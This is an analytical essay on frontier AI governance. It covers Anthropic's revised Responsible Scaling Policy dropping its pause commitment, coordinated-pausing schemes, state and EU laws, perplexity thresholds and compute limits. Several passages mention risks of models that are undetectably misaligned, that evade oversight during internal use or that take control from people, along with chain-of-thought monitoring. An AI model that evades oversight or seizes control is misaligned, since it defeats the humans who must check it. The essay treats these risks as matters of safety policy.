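Anthropic described version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that this promise had an exception, which widened over time. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to stop. From October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

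In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Acting alone, it would keep at least its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Its recommendations for the industry are more demanding and include stronger security for models that can automate AI research.

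Anthropic also promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it would grade itself on but did not consider firm commitments. In its regular Risk Reports, it must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models pose similar ones. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer normally approve these reports. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Outside review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research) and the public version leaves out important information.

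Two promises to delay survive in an appendix, and both depend on competitors.

| Anthropic's position | Rivals' safeguards | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Clear lead with a highly capable model | Any | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or it loses the lead |
| No clear lead | Every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards appear at least as good |
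| No clear lead | At least one such rival can't make that argument | None |

The first row applies only if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and also has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It must then delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The standard of proof is much higher for starting a delay, which requires clear evidence, than for ending one, which requires only a change in Anthropic's belief.

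The last row probably describes most of the situations Anthropic will face, because the leading companies are usually close together and the promise no longer applies if even one rival is careless.

The wording of the lead clause is unchanged in version 3.4, but Anthropic has twice changed which models count as highly capable. In version 3.0, the test was a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In version 3.1, Anthropic added a second test, whether models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a broadly competitive cost. The July revision then narrowed the clause's scope by excluding cases where overall progress is steady or slowing.

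Later versions changed who checks the company's judgement. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to comment on each Risk Report, while version 3.1 asked only for internal feedback. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to show the full report to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could see it. The Trust's new power is the most useful of these changes because it lets a body other than management request an outside review.

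### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's first reason for dropping the pause was that thresholds had proved hard to measure. It had hoped to use the public crossing of a threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act, but ambiguous results made a weak case. This is a good reason to expect thresholds to be less persuasive, but a weaker reason to drop a pause, because version 2.2 already required Anthropic to act when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, as it did with Claude Opus 4. Version 3 still has the measurement problem, since the lead clause and compulsory outside review both depend on a threshold that Anthropic keeps having to redefine.

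Williams and Freund report a related argument that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic resisted this incentive with Opus 4, but the ASL-3 safeguards were affordable and nearly ready. The incentive would be much stronger if declaring a threshold crossed could stop development for a year. Version 3.0 weakens the incentive by giving that declaration less severe consequences for the company, but this also means the declaration gives the public less protection.

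The second reason was that a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited RAND's highest security level, SL5, which is designed to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND says SL5 is "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. But Anthropic's recommendations for automated research call for roughly SL4, one level lower, so the example doesn't show that the security it recommends is impossible. Achieving it may still be extremely expensive.

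Even if Anthropic couldn't build the safeguards, it could still pause. The original promise was meant for exactly this case, where a company has a dangerous model and can't protect it. Anthropic could have met the promise on paper by defining its higher safety levels loosely, and it deserves credit for refusing to do so. But the difficulty of building the safeguards explains only why Anthropic might have to pause, so its case for continuing depends on its third reason.

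Anthropic argued that a pause by one company alone could make the world less safe. If a careful company stopped and others continued, it said, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Whether this is right depends on how much the careful company influences the others.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a careless rival's model carries a 4% chance of catastrophe, and that Anthropic would add 2 percentage points by going ahead without adequate safeguards. If Anthropic's research and example then cut the rival's risk to 3%, the total would be about 5%, and Anthropic should have paused. If they cut it to 1%, the total would be about 3%, and going ahead would have been better.

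Amodei offers some evidence of influence. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. The effect may well be real, though thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worried that candidates might name a practice only to show that they would fit in. thezvi also pointed out that while Anthropic encourages rivals to be safer, it draws them into a race for more powerful AI, which would raise the rival's 4% in the example above.

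Anthropic's old promise to pause was part of its influence on other developers. Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks like its policy, and Anthropic counts the early adoptions by OpenAI and Google DeepMind as a success. Anthropic can expect to lose some of that influence by giving up the most demanding part of the policy, which weakens the argument for continuing to develop frontier AI.

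Anthropic also acknowledged in February that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the promise until that situation arose, because the escape clause already covered a competitor with weak safeguards. Williams and Freund reply that invoking the clause would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that it was adding little risk. The same temptation exists in version 3.0, which lets Anthropic compare its risk with everyone else's. But version 3.0 has a better safeguard against it, because the board and the Trust must approve the comparison when it plays a major role.

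The fourth reason was that governments had been slow to act. In February, Anthropic wrote that American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and that safety had gained little traction at the federal level. This was a fair account, and by November the company could cite only voluntary agreements and early steps between governments. But a pause might have been one of the few ways to change the politics. Williams and Freund argue that it would have been a credible signal of serious risk and could have spurred others to act, while a Risk Report in which the company admits a high risk but defends going ahead will not have the same effect. They also argue that, by Anthropic's own logic, it should be pushing harder for regulation.

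### What the promise was worth

If Anthropic had released an unsafe model while the promise was in force, it would have publicly broken its word. That gave staff who wanted to delay a release an argument, and made it harder for managers to overrule them. Williams and Freund accept that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They worry less about this than some critics do, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause and because of the escape clause.

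Holden Karnofsky, who had argued publicly for if-then commitments in 2024, led the work on version 3.0. In a blog post that Williams and Freund quote, he called the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause the biggest change in the new version. Critics replied that the commitment had been stronger than "implied". I think they are right about the wording, because version 2.2 used the word "commitment" and specified when Anthropic would stop a training run. I find Karnofsky more convincing on what the promise would have achieved, because Anthropic could have set it aside as soon as a careless competitor caught up.

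Outsiders had nevertheless relied on the promise. Many thought it was binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them. Employees may have relied on it too. Amodei says that many people joined the company because of its responsible practices, and a promise to stop was among the best known of these. They had no guarantee that the policy would stay the same, since Anthropic had always called it a living document. But if a company withdraws a promise that helped it hire, it should expect people to trust its next promise less.

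The complaint was still current in October, when thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discussed a list of grievances from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. The list included the loss of the promise and a separate compliance framework that, according to Calvin, has no binding rules on internal use. Amodei answered with a list of choices that had lost Anthropic money or influence, including its strict biology filters and the delay of Mythos. thezvi agreed that the losses were substantial, though he thought other considerations had forced the company to make several of those choices.

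Amodei's list is evidence that Anthropic's leaders sometimes put safety ahead of revenue. But outsiders can't learn from it what those leaders will do when the stakes are much higher, and a promise is meant to give them that information. The leaders who judge whether to pause also have a lot to gain from deciding against it, since pausing costs the company money.

Case-by-case judgement can deal with dangers missing from the rules, an advantage its critics tend to overlook. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed hacking as an ability under assessment, and according to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 removed the reference without explanation. Within two months, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of hacking skills that the policy didn't cover. But a promise to pause at certain thresholds wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from being more careful elsewhere, so the example supports adding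 judgement to a rule more than replacing the rule with judgement.

### What an outsider can check

If a company breaks a fixed rule, critics can point to the breach without having to win an argument about risk, but they have to be able to detect it. To show that Anthropic had broken its old promise, a critic would have needed to know that a model had crossed a threshold, that the required safeguards were missing, and that the company was still training or using the model. Anthropic knew all of this first, and its staff decided whether the thresholds and standards had been met. A release without the announced safeguards would have been obvious, but a training run that should have stopped could have stayed secret.

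Some parts of version 3.0 are easier to check because they have dates. In the Roadmap, Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as effectively as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed this work on 6 October. It compared an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. Anyone can confirm that Anthropic announced the result before the deadline, but the company made the comparison itself.

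Goals can also be easy to meet. By April, Anthropic had achieved its goal of launching ambitious security research projects, which required it only to start them. It then set more detailed goals for them. In its October roadmap, Anthropic promises a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Outsiders will be able to check in January whether the framework exists, but they may disagree about its quality.

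Risk Reports explain a company's reasoning more fully than a binding promise to pause does, but they leave more open to dispute. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic judged it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, pervasive misalignment that it had failed to find. If they did, it thought its defences were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. A reader may reasonably find "somewhat likely" alarming, but can't accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule, because its policy sets no level of confidence below which it must stop. The reader has to show that the reasoning is wrong, using evidence that Anthropic selected. The report also includes Claude's review of this assessment, which might catch mistakes but is hardly independent, since Claude is Anthropic's own model.

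Qualified outsiders can still evaluate such a report. thezvi noted that METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk reporting but agreed that the risk was low. METR's assessment is more useful than knowing only that the company had complied with its policy. Under the old promise, an outsider might have learned that Anthropic had the required safeguards but not why anyone thought they were enough.

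Williams and Freund at first criticised version 3.0 but came to see it more favourably, largely because of this transparency. They compared three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company won't keep. I agree that an empty promise is worse than none. But a company can promise to pause and also publish its reasons, and having to explain its decisions in detail would make it harder to misuse an escape clause.

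### What happened after the change

The dropped promise would have mattered within nine months. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, citing Gizmodo, reported that Anthropic warned investors on 2 November, in a filing ahead of its public share offering, that it might be approaching its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. In a revised filing eight days later, the company said the threshold should be considered reached. HeadTopics' *Anthropic impulsa IA autoevolutiva ante alertas de riesgos catastróficos* links that decision to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up.

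The highest AI research threshold in the old policy used a very similar measure. Reaching it would have required Anthropic to stop unless it had the safeguards for that level or could use the escape clause. The security safeguards probably had to protect against theft by states. Under version 3, the same finding leads to steps such as wider monitoring and more intensive testing, and Anthropic must delay only if one of its two promises about competitors applies. Whether the lead clause applies depends on how close Anthropic thinks its competitors are.

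Anthropic then chose to do part of what the old promise would have required. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had paused general release of new advanced models, had postponed pretraining, and was setting up new computing systems that would better protect its model weights. This counts against the claim that a company will pause only if a rule forces it to. It also suggests that one company can improve its security by slowing down, which weakens Anthropic's second reason for giving up the promise.

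The delay was much milder than the old promise, though. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to wait until the safeguards were good enough, however long that took.

Outside pressure at the time also favoured caution. On the eve of Anthropic's stock market debut, a group led by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, accused it of using safety as an image to attract investors and staff. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described mounting criticism from a safety community that the company had once counted as its closest ally. I don't know how much this influenced Amodei, who presented the delay as a precaution. But leaders who decide case by case can respond to whichever pressure is strongest, and in another year that might come from shareholders who want the next model sooner.

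OpenAI had a written rule, but it paused only partly with Astra. The company could satisfy the rule's clause by specifying its own safeguards, so the partial pause shows a weakness in that clause more than in fixed rules generally.

Neither company has faced a long pause with no clear end while a rival is close behind, which is the situation a binding promise is meant for. Their conduct in 2026 shows that leaders will sometimes accept short delays without being forced to, but it is weak evidence of whether they would accept a delay of a year.

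### A narrower promise

Anthropic could have retained a promise to pause if it could not maintain the safeguards it already had. It says it will maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever other companies do, but Williams and Freund found it unclear whether it would pause if it couldn't meet that commitment. None of Anthropic's four reasons justifies leaving this open. The company built these safeguards on its own at a reasonable cost, without waiting for governments, and it applies them even when a test result is uncertain. If they failed, a pause would probably be short because Anthropic already knows how to build them.

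A company could make pausing the default when it needs safeguards that nobody has built yet, and let its board lift the pause. The board would have to publish its reasons before work resumed, including how much risk it was accepting and which competitor had made waiting seem worse. Outsiders could then check whether the company had followed the procedure and use the published evidence to debate the board's judgement. Anthropic already requires its board and the Trust to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals. Its policy does not currently require development to stop while they decide, so the main change would be a pause during that time.

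## Making the same triggers bind several companies

A company that pauses alone bears all the lost time and sales, while everyone shares the benefit of lower risk, including rivals that kept working. In an invented example, two evenly matched companies each lose 3 points by pausing, and each pause makes the world safer, which is worth 2 points to both companies. If both pause, each gains 4 points, loses 3 and comes out 1 point ahead. But a company's own pause returns only 2 of the 3 points it loses, so each does better by carrying on, whatever the other does. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, neither company pauses and both end up 1 point worse off than if both had.

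Companies do sometimes pause alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, so the real trade-off can't always be this unfavourable. But in November OpenAI wrote that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counted four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November, shortly before Anthropic announced its delay. These releases show that a company that waits risks falling behind its competitors, though not that Google was careless.

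The Seoul commitments of 2024 left the problem unsolved because each company chose its own threshold and judged for itself whether it had stayed below it. A rule that binds several companies needs a trigger that means the same thing at each of them, and the other companies must be able to find out if one reaches it and continues anyway.

### Coordinated pausing

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer would pause certain research and development work, and the other developers would learn of the failure and pause related work too. The developers would then study the capability, put precautions in place, and restart only when they reach agreed safety thresholds. The process would repeat each time a model fails.

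A company whose policy binds only itself falls behind if it discovers a dangerous ability, so it has a reason not to look very hard. If the same triggers make its rivals stop as well, it keeps its place. A company could try to hold up a competitor by raising a false alarm, but it would have to stop its own work too. The temptation would be greatest for a company that is behind and has little comparable work to pause.

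The industry is still far from binding several companies to the same triggers. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026 and told the public why, no rule required Anthropic or Google to stop comparable work.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. The table adds an obvious weakness of each.

| Version | Why developers would pause | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | The public may never hear about the failed test |
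| Agreement between developers | They have promised one another | Antitrust law; companies that don't join |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests everyone's models, and all have agreed to pause if any model fails | One mistaken test could stop the whole group |
| Legal requirement | The law requires both the tests and the pause | Slow to pass, and hard to enforce abroad |

Antitrust law bars competitors from agreeing to limit output, and an agreement to delay new models looks much like such an agreement. Good motives may not make it legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Alaga and Schuett named antitrust as one of the main obstacles to their scheme. A shared auditor would reduce the need for rivals to exchange secrets, but their promise to obey the auditor would still be an agreement between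 competitors.

Amodei faced the same difficulty in September 2026, when he called for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), that support would include an antitrust exemption from the US government. A legal requirement to pause avoids the problem because each company would be obeying the state.

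### What the law requires now

Current laws mostly require developers to publish a safety policy and report on it, and far fewer let a government stop a model.

| Law | Main duties of the developer | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it |
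| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents | None |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Similar to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Transparency, with audits | None |

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it. The Commission can first discuss the problem with the developer, and can make any measures the developer offers legally binding. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer that refuses a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

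The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission's power comes late for a danger that appears in training. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, applies earlier. Signatories agree to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must withhold or recall the model if necessary, add safeguards and reassess the risks before proceeding.

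The Code's rule is the closest thing to a pause clause that several companies have accepted in the same words. But each signatory sets and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models and both claim to comply. Signing is also optional, and Meta, which declined, has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

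California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most strictly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must describe their capability thresholds, the safeguards tied to them, and how they review both when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. The law covers the risk that a model will evade oversight during internal use, and developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of such risks.

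SB 53 doesn't specify a level at which anyone must stop. It does require a company to follow the framework it publishes, so a company that promised to pause and then didn't could be fined up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is 0.2% of a year's sales, whereas the European maximum would be 3% or more. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

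Making promises enforceable gives companies a reason to promise less. thezvi pointed out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and took this as evidence that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". Separating them may be sensible legal drafting, but it means the state enforces the weaker document.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that ban, brought the law close to California's, and added an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Illinois, SB 315 adds audits, which can show that a company has departed from its own policy but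 can't strengthen a weak policy.

California considered a stop rule before any of these. SB 1047 would have required that, before training a model, developers of the largest models have a way to shut it down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

In June 2026, the US government used export controls to take Fable 5 off the market. But export law contains no standard for how safe a model must be, so other companies learned little from the episode about how safe their own models had to be.

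### A power to block models

Amodei had asked for a more suitable power that same month in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to aircraft and drugs, and said that government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed to meet high safety standards. An outside body would have to test each powerful model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. That body could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government had authorised and inspected.

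Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that the accompanying proposal would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The rules would apply only to companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Anthropic acknowledged that the power to block a model went beyond existing law and the bills then before Congress.

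The comparison with aircraft suggests a stricter rule than the one Amodei proposed in June. An airliner can't carry passengers until a regulator has certified it. Under Amodei's proposal, the government could block a model if it determined that the risks were unacceptable in light of an outside assessment. If the evidence was unclear, as it was for biology with Claude Opus 4, the release would presumably go ahead. Requiring approval first would hold the model back in such cases, but it would also make the regulator's delays much more harmful.

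On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (the waiting period for new models), and pacing the frontier as a whole. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes the pacing principle as mandatory safety thresholds for companies to meet before advancing their models further. This is close to the legally required version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, except that a company would stop because of its own model and not because a rival's had failed.

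The biggest change from June is that the government could, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), block training and internal use as well as commercial release, subject to a defined administrative process. A developer would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. The change follows from the summer's incidents, since a power to block releases would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

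thezvi supported the principles but doubted that they would have much force. The leading companies already test their models before release, and often let outsiders test them too, so a duty to test would change little by itself. What matters is which results would lead to a block, and Amodei's outline leaves that to whoever drafts the law. The choice is hard to make in advance. In a footnote to his June essay, Amodei warned that when a company gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements, the ones that matter very little can end up taking 95% of the compliance effort, while large dangers turn out to be missing from the list. A company can rewrite its own policy in weeks, but Congress can't rewrite a statute that fast. The obvious compromise is for the law to fix the power and the procedure, and for an agency to set the thresholds and update them.

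Some lawmakers think slowing down is not enough. Common Dreams reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. A ban would avoid negotiating a series of thresholds, but someone would still have to decide which model was the first to be too powerful.

### A shared measure: perplexity

Companies bound by the same trigger need a way to compare their models. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They called perplexity, used alongside other tests, the most promising basis for those thresholds. To pass the first threshold, a company would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what the model was doing.

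Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before, with lower values meaning better predictions. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If a model always gave the right token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity would be −ln(0.5), or 0.69, and its perplexity would be 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options.

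OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The third column below gives the converted figures, assuming that OpenAI used natural logarithms.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that appeared, or that Pachocki expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
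| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Not yet reached | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kinds |

Pachocki argues that ordinary tests go out of date, while this measure has stayed useful from GPT-2 onwards. He also expects AI to start making discoveries about pretraining, perhaps as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring could keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and on a concrete milestone they must reach before crossing it, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

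A limit of this kind would have a practical advantage over most capability thresholds, because developers can measure prediction during pretraining and could stop a run before it exceeded the limit. They usually learn whether a model can break into a hardened browser only after training the model.

But Pachocki can't say what a model will be able to do at 0.70, and admits that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at the earlier levels. The number is therefore more a warning sign than a measure of danger. Compute thresholds have the same weakness. Still, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity thought perplexity was much better than compute alone for this purpose, because so much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

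One problem Pachocki listed with the measure is that companies train and test on different data, which makes their results hard to compare. His own figures come from predicting OpenAI's internal code, which rivals can't use. Companies may also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total score of 80, where lower is better. If one company's software divides the passage into 100 tokens, its model scores 0.80 per token. If the other's divides it into 80 longer tokens, its model scores 1.00 and looks weaker. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, and a neutral body could hold a secret set of test passages. Adjusting for differences in training data would be harder, for example if one company trained mostly on code and another on ordinary prose.

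The measure also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observed that OpenAI's figures hardly differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Reasoning and reinforcement learning had made the models much more capable in that time. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress, and a company that reached the limit could keep improving its models through the later stages of training.

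Pachocki's last caveat is that the score has a floor, because some text is unpredictable, and nobody knows where that floor is. Near the floor, a small improvement in the score would represent a large gain in ability. If the floor were 0.60, for example, going from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of the remaining avoidable error, while going from 0.95 to 0.90 would remove only a seventh. Evenly spaced limits would therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

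No other company had published comparable figures when Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* covered the proposal. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that Pachocki had set neither a first limit nor a date. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cited a Reuters report that he also hadn't specified the milestone or who would verify it. Altman called the wider plan a "high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot", in a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Perplexity already seems useful as one of several triggers for closer inspection, but it isn't ready to be the line at which companies must stop.

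### Limits on computing, model age and risk

A government could also limit what companies do with their models and computers, and so rely less on measuring ability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively suggested several such rules for the United States in *How to pace the US frontier*. The group wrote them in about a week, after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support tools for pacing development.

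The simplest option is a temporary pause in which companies may use their computers only to serve outside customers. They would keep earning revenue but couldn't train anything. The government would then let research restart at a slower pace by requiring, for example, that 70% of computing go to customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. A hypothetical company that had been using half its computing to develop new capabilities would have to cut that work by 90%.

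The group would make companies publish their safety research, because it is hard to tell apart from capability research. A company that used its safety allocation to improve its models would then have to share the results with its competitors. But some safety work needs secret code, and companies may refuse to use their best methods if they have to reveal them. The group would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the rule was working.

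It also proposes letting companies use an AI model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier, a much longer wait than Amodei's. A government would choose between this rule and the minimum shares of computing.

In the long run, the group would prefer a ceiling on each company's risk, as estimated by outside assessors. Its example is a ceiling of about 1% a month on the risk that AI permanently takes control from people. If three companies each ran an independent risk of 0.95% a month for 18 months, the chance of at least one such disaster would be about 40%. The group acknowledges that this is enormous and notes that American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. In the same example, the assessors put the risk from an unrestrained race at 75%. The group offers these numbers only as an illustration and says it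 is highly uncertain about the real ones.

A ceiling on risk would reward a company for choosing a slower but safer design, which a limit on computing doesn't do. It would also slow work most when the danger was greatest, whereas the group says its minimum shares of computing would gain most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak. But the assessors would be estimating something that has never happened, under pressure from companies with a great deal of money at stake, and a biased estimate would be hard to expose. An auditor can count the chips serving customers, so the computing rule, though cruder, looks safer to enforce for the next few years.

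The proposals differ on timing as well. The group is confident that strong limits would be right once a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether strict limits should begin now. They all favour trying a moderate version immediately, so that the institutions exist when they are needed.

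### Checking companies and countries

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models and published the results. They could do this because anyone can use a released model. Neither company would readily show a competitor what it is training, so checks on training need an outsider that both will let in. METR, which has had access at both companies, is the closest existing thing to Alaga and Schuett's shared auditor, but it can't order anyone to pause.

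Trusted checks could change the companies' incentives even without a law. In the example at the start, each company gained by carrying on because it chose only once. If companies can see what the others do month after month, each can slow down as long as the rest do, and speed up again if one cheats. The AI Futures Project makes this argument for outside risk assessments, and admits that the arrangement would be fragile because one defector could restart the race.

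The group thinks auditors inside the companies and protection for whistleblowers would be enough to enforce its rules within one country. Technical methods could add certainty. For example, a secure chip can certify which program it ran, and a zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation followed the rules without revealing its contents. A company would probably have to tamper physically with its own data centres to defeat these methods.

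A government could do that, so an agreement between countries needs stronger checks. The group suggests devices on the cables between chips, which could show whether a data centre is training a model or only serving customers. Each side would also have to look for the other's secret data centres. China and the United States have taken a much smaller step by agreeing to set up a hotline for AI incidents. The hotline resembles the notification in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, but without a duty to stop afterwards.

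Neither the US nor the Chinese government seems ready for more. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that in September President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies". Amodei had compared a limit on self-improving AI to the Cold War treaties that capped nuclear missiles, and thought such a limit barely possible.

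National rules can still reach some foreign developers. The EU's rules apply to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it trained the model, so a company that wants European customers has a reason to comply. The rules don't affect a model that a foreign company or army keeps for itself, and a recall can't retrieve published weights. In June, Amodei proposed that democracies apply another kind of pressure by sharing advanced chips only with countries that adopt common safety rules.

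The AI Futures Project argues that American limits would be worthwhile even if China refused to adopt them. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much Chinese progress comes from learning from American models and methods. A foreign state could probably now steal a new American model soon after it was finished. If companies used a slower period to secure their weights, they might end up with a larger lead than if they had raced. The argument depends heavily on companies improving their security, since a pause without that would use up the lead.

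### Who writes the rules

Some people suspect the motives of the companies proposing these limits, because the limits would bind those same companies. Hot Air, a conservative site, argued that Amodei wants regulation that depends on auditors and institutions with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a video start-up, objected that rules written for laboratories with many lawyers would let established companies shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker. He also thought Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

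On competition, Anthropic would reply that its June proposal exempts small companies. It does, but this only partly answers Le Pogam, because a start-up would become subject to the rules just as it grew large enough to challenge the leaders. A limit on progress could also protect whichever company is ahead when the limit begins. However, a power to block training would first affect the companies with the most capable models, and Anthropic told investors in November that its own models should be considered to have reached its threshold for accelerating AI research.

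Amodei's position on other laws is better evidence of his motives. He opposes having Congress override stricter state laws or shield companies from lawsuits if they follow the federal ones, both of which a company looking for protection would ask for. He wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes a contrasting plan, published in June by another frontier developer, to put the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then stop states from going further. That plan would give companies a single national standard, and would also prevent any state from adding the power to stop a model, which those three laws lack.

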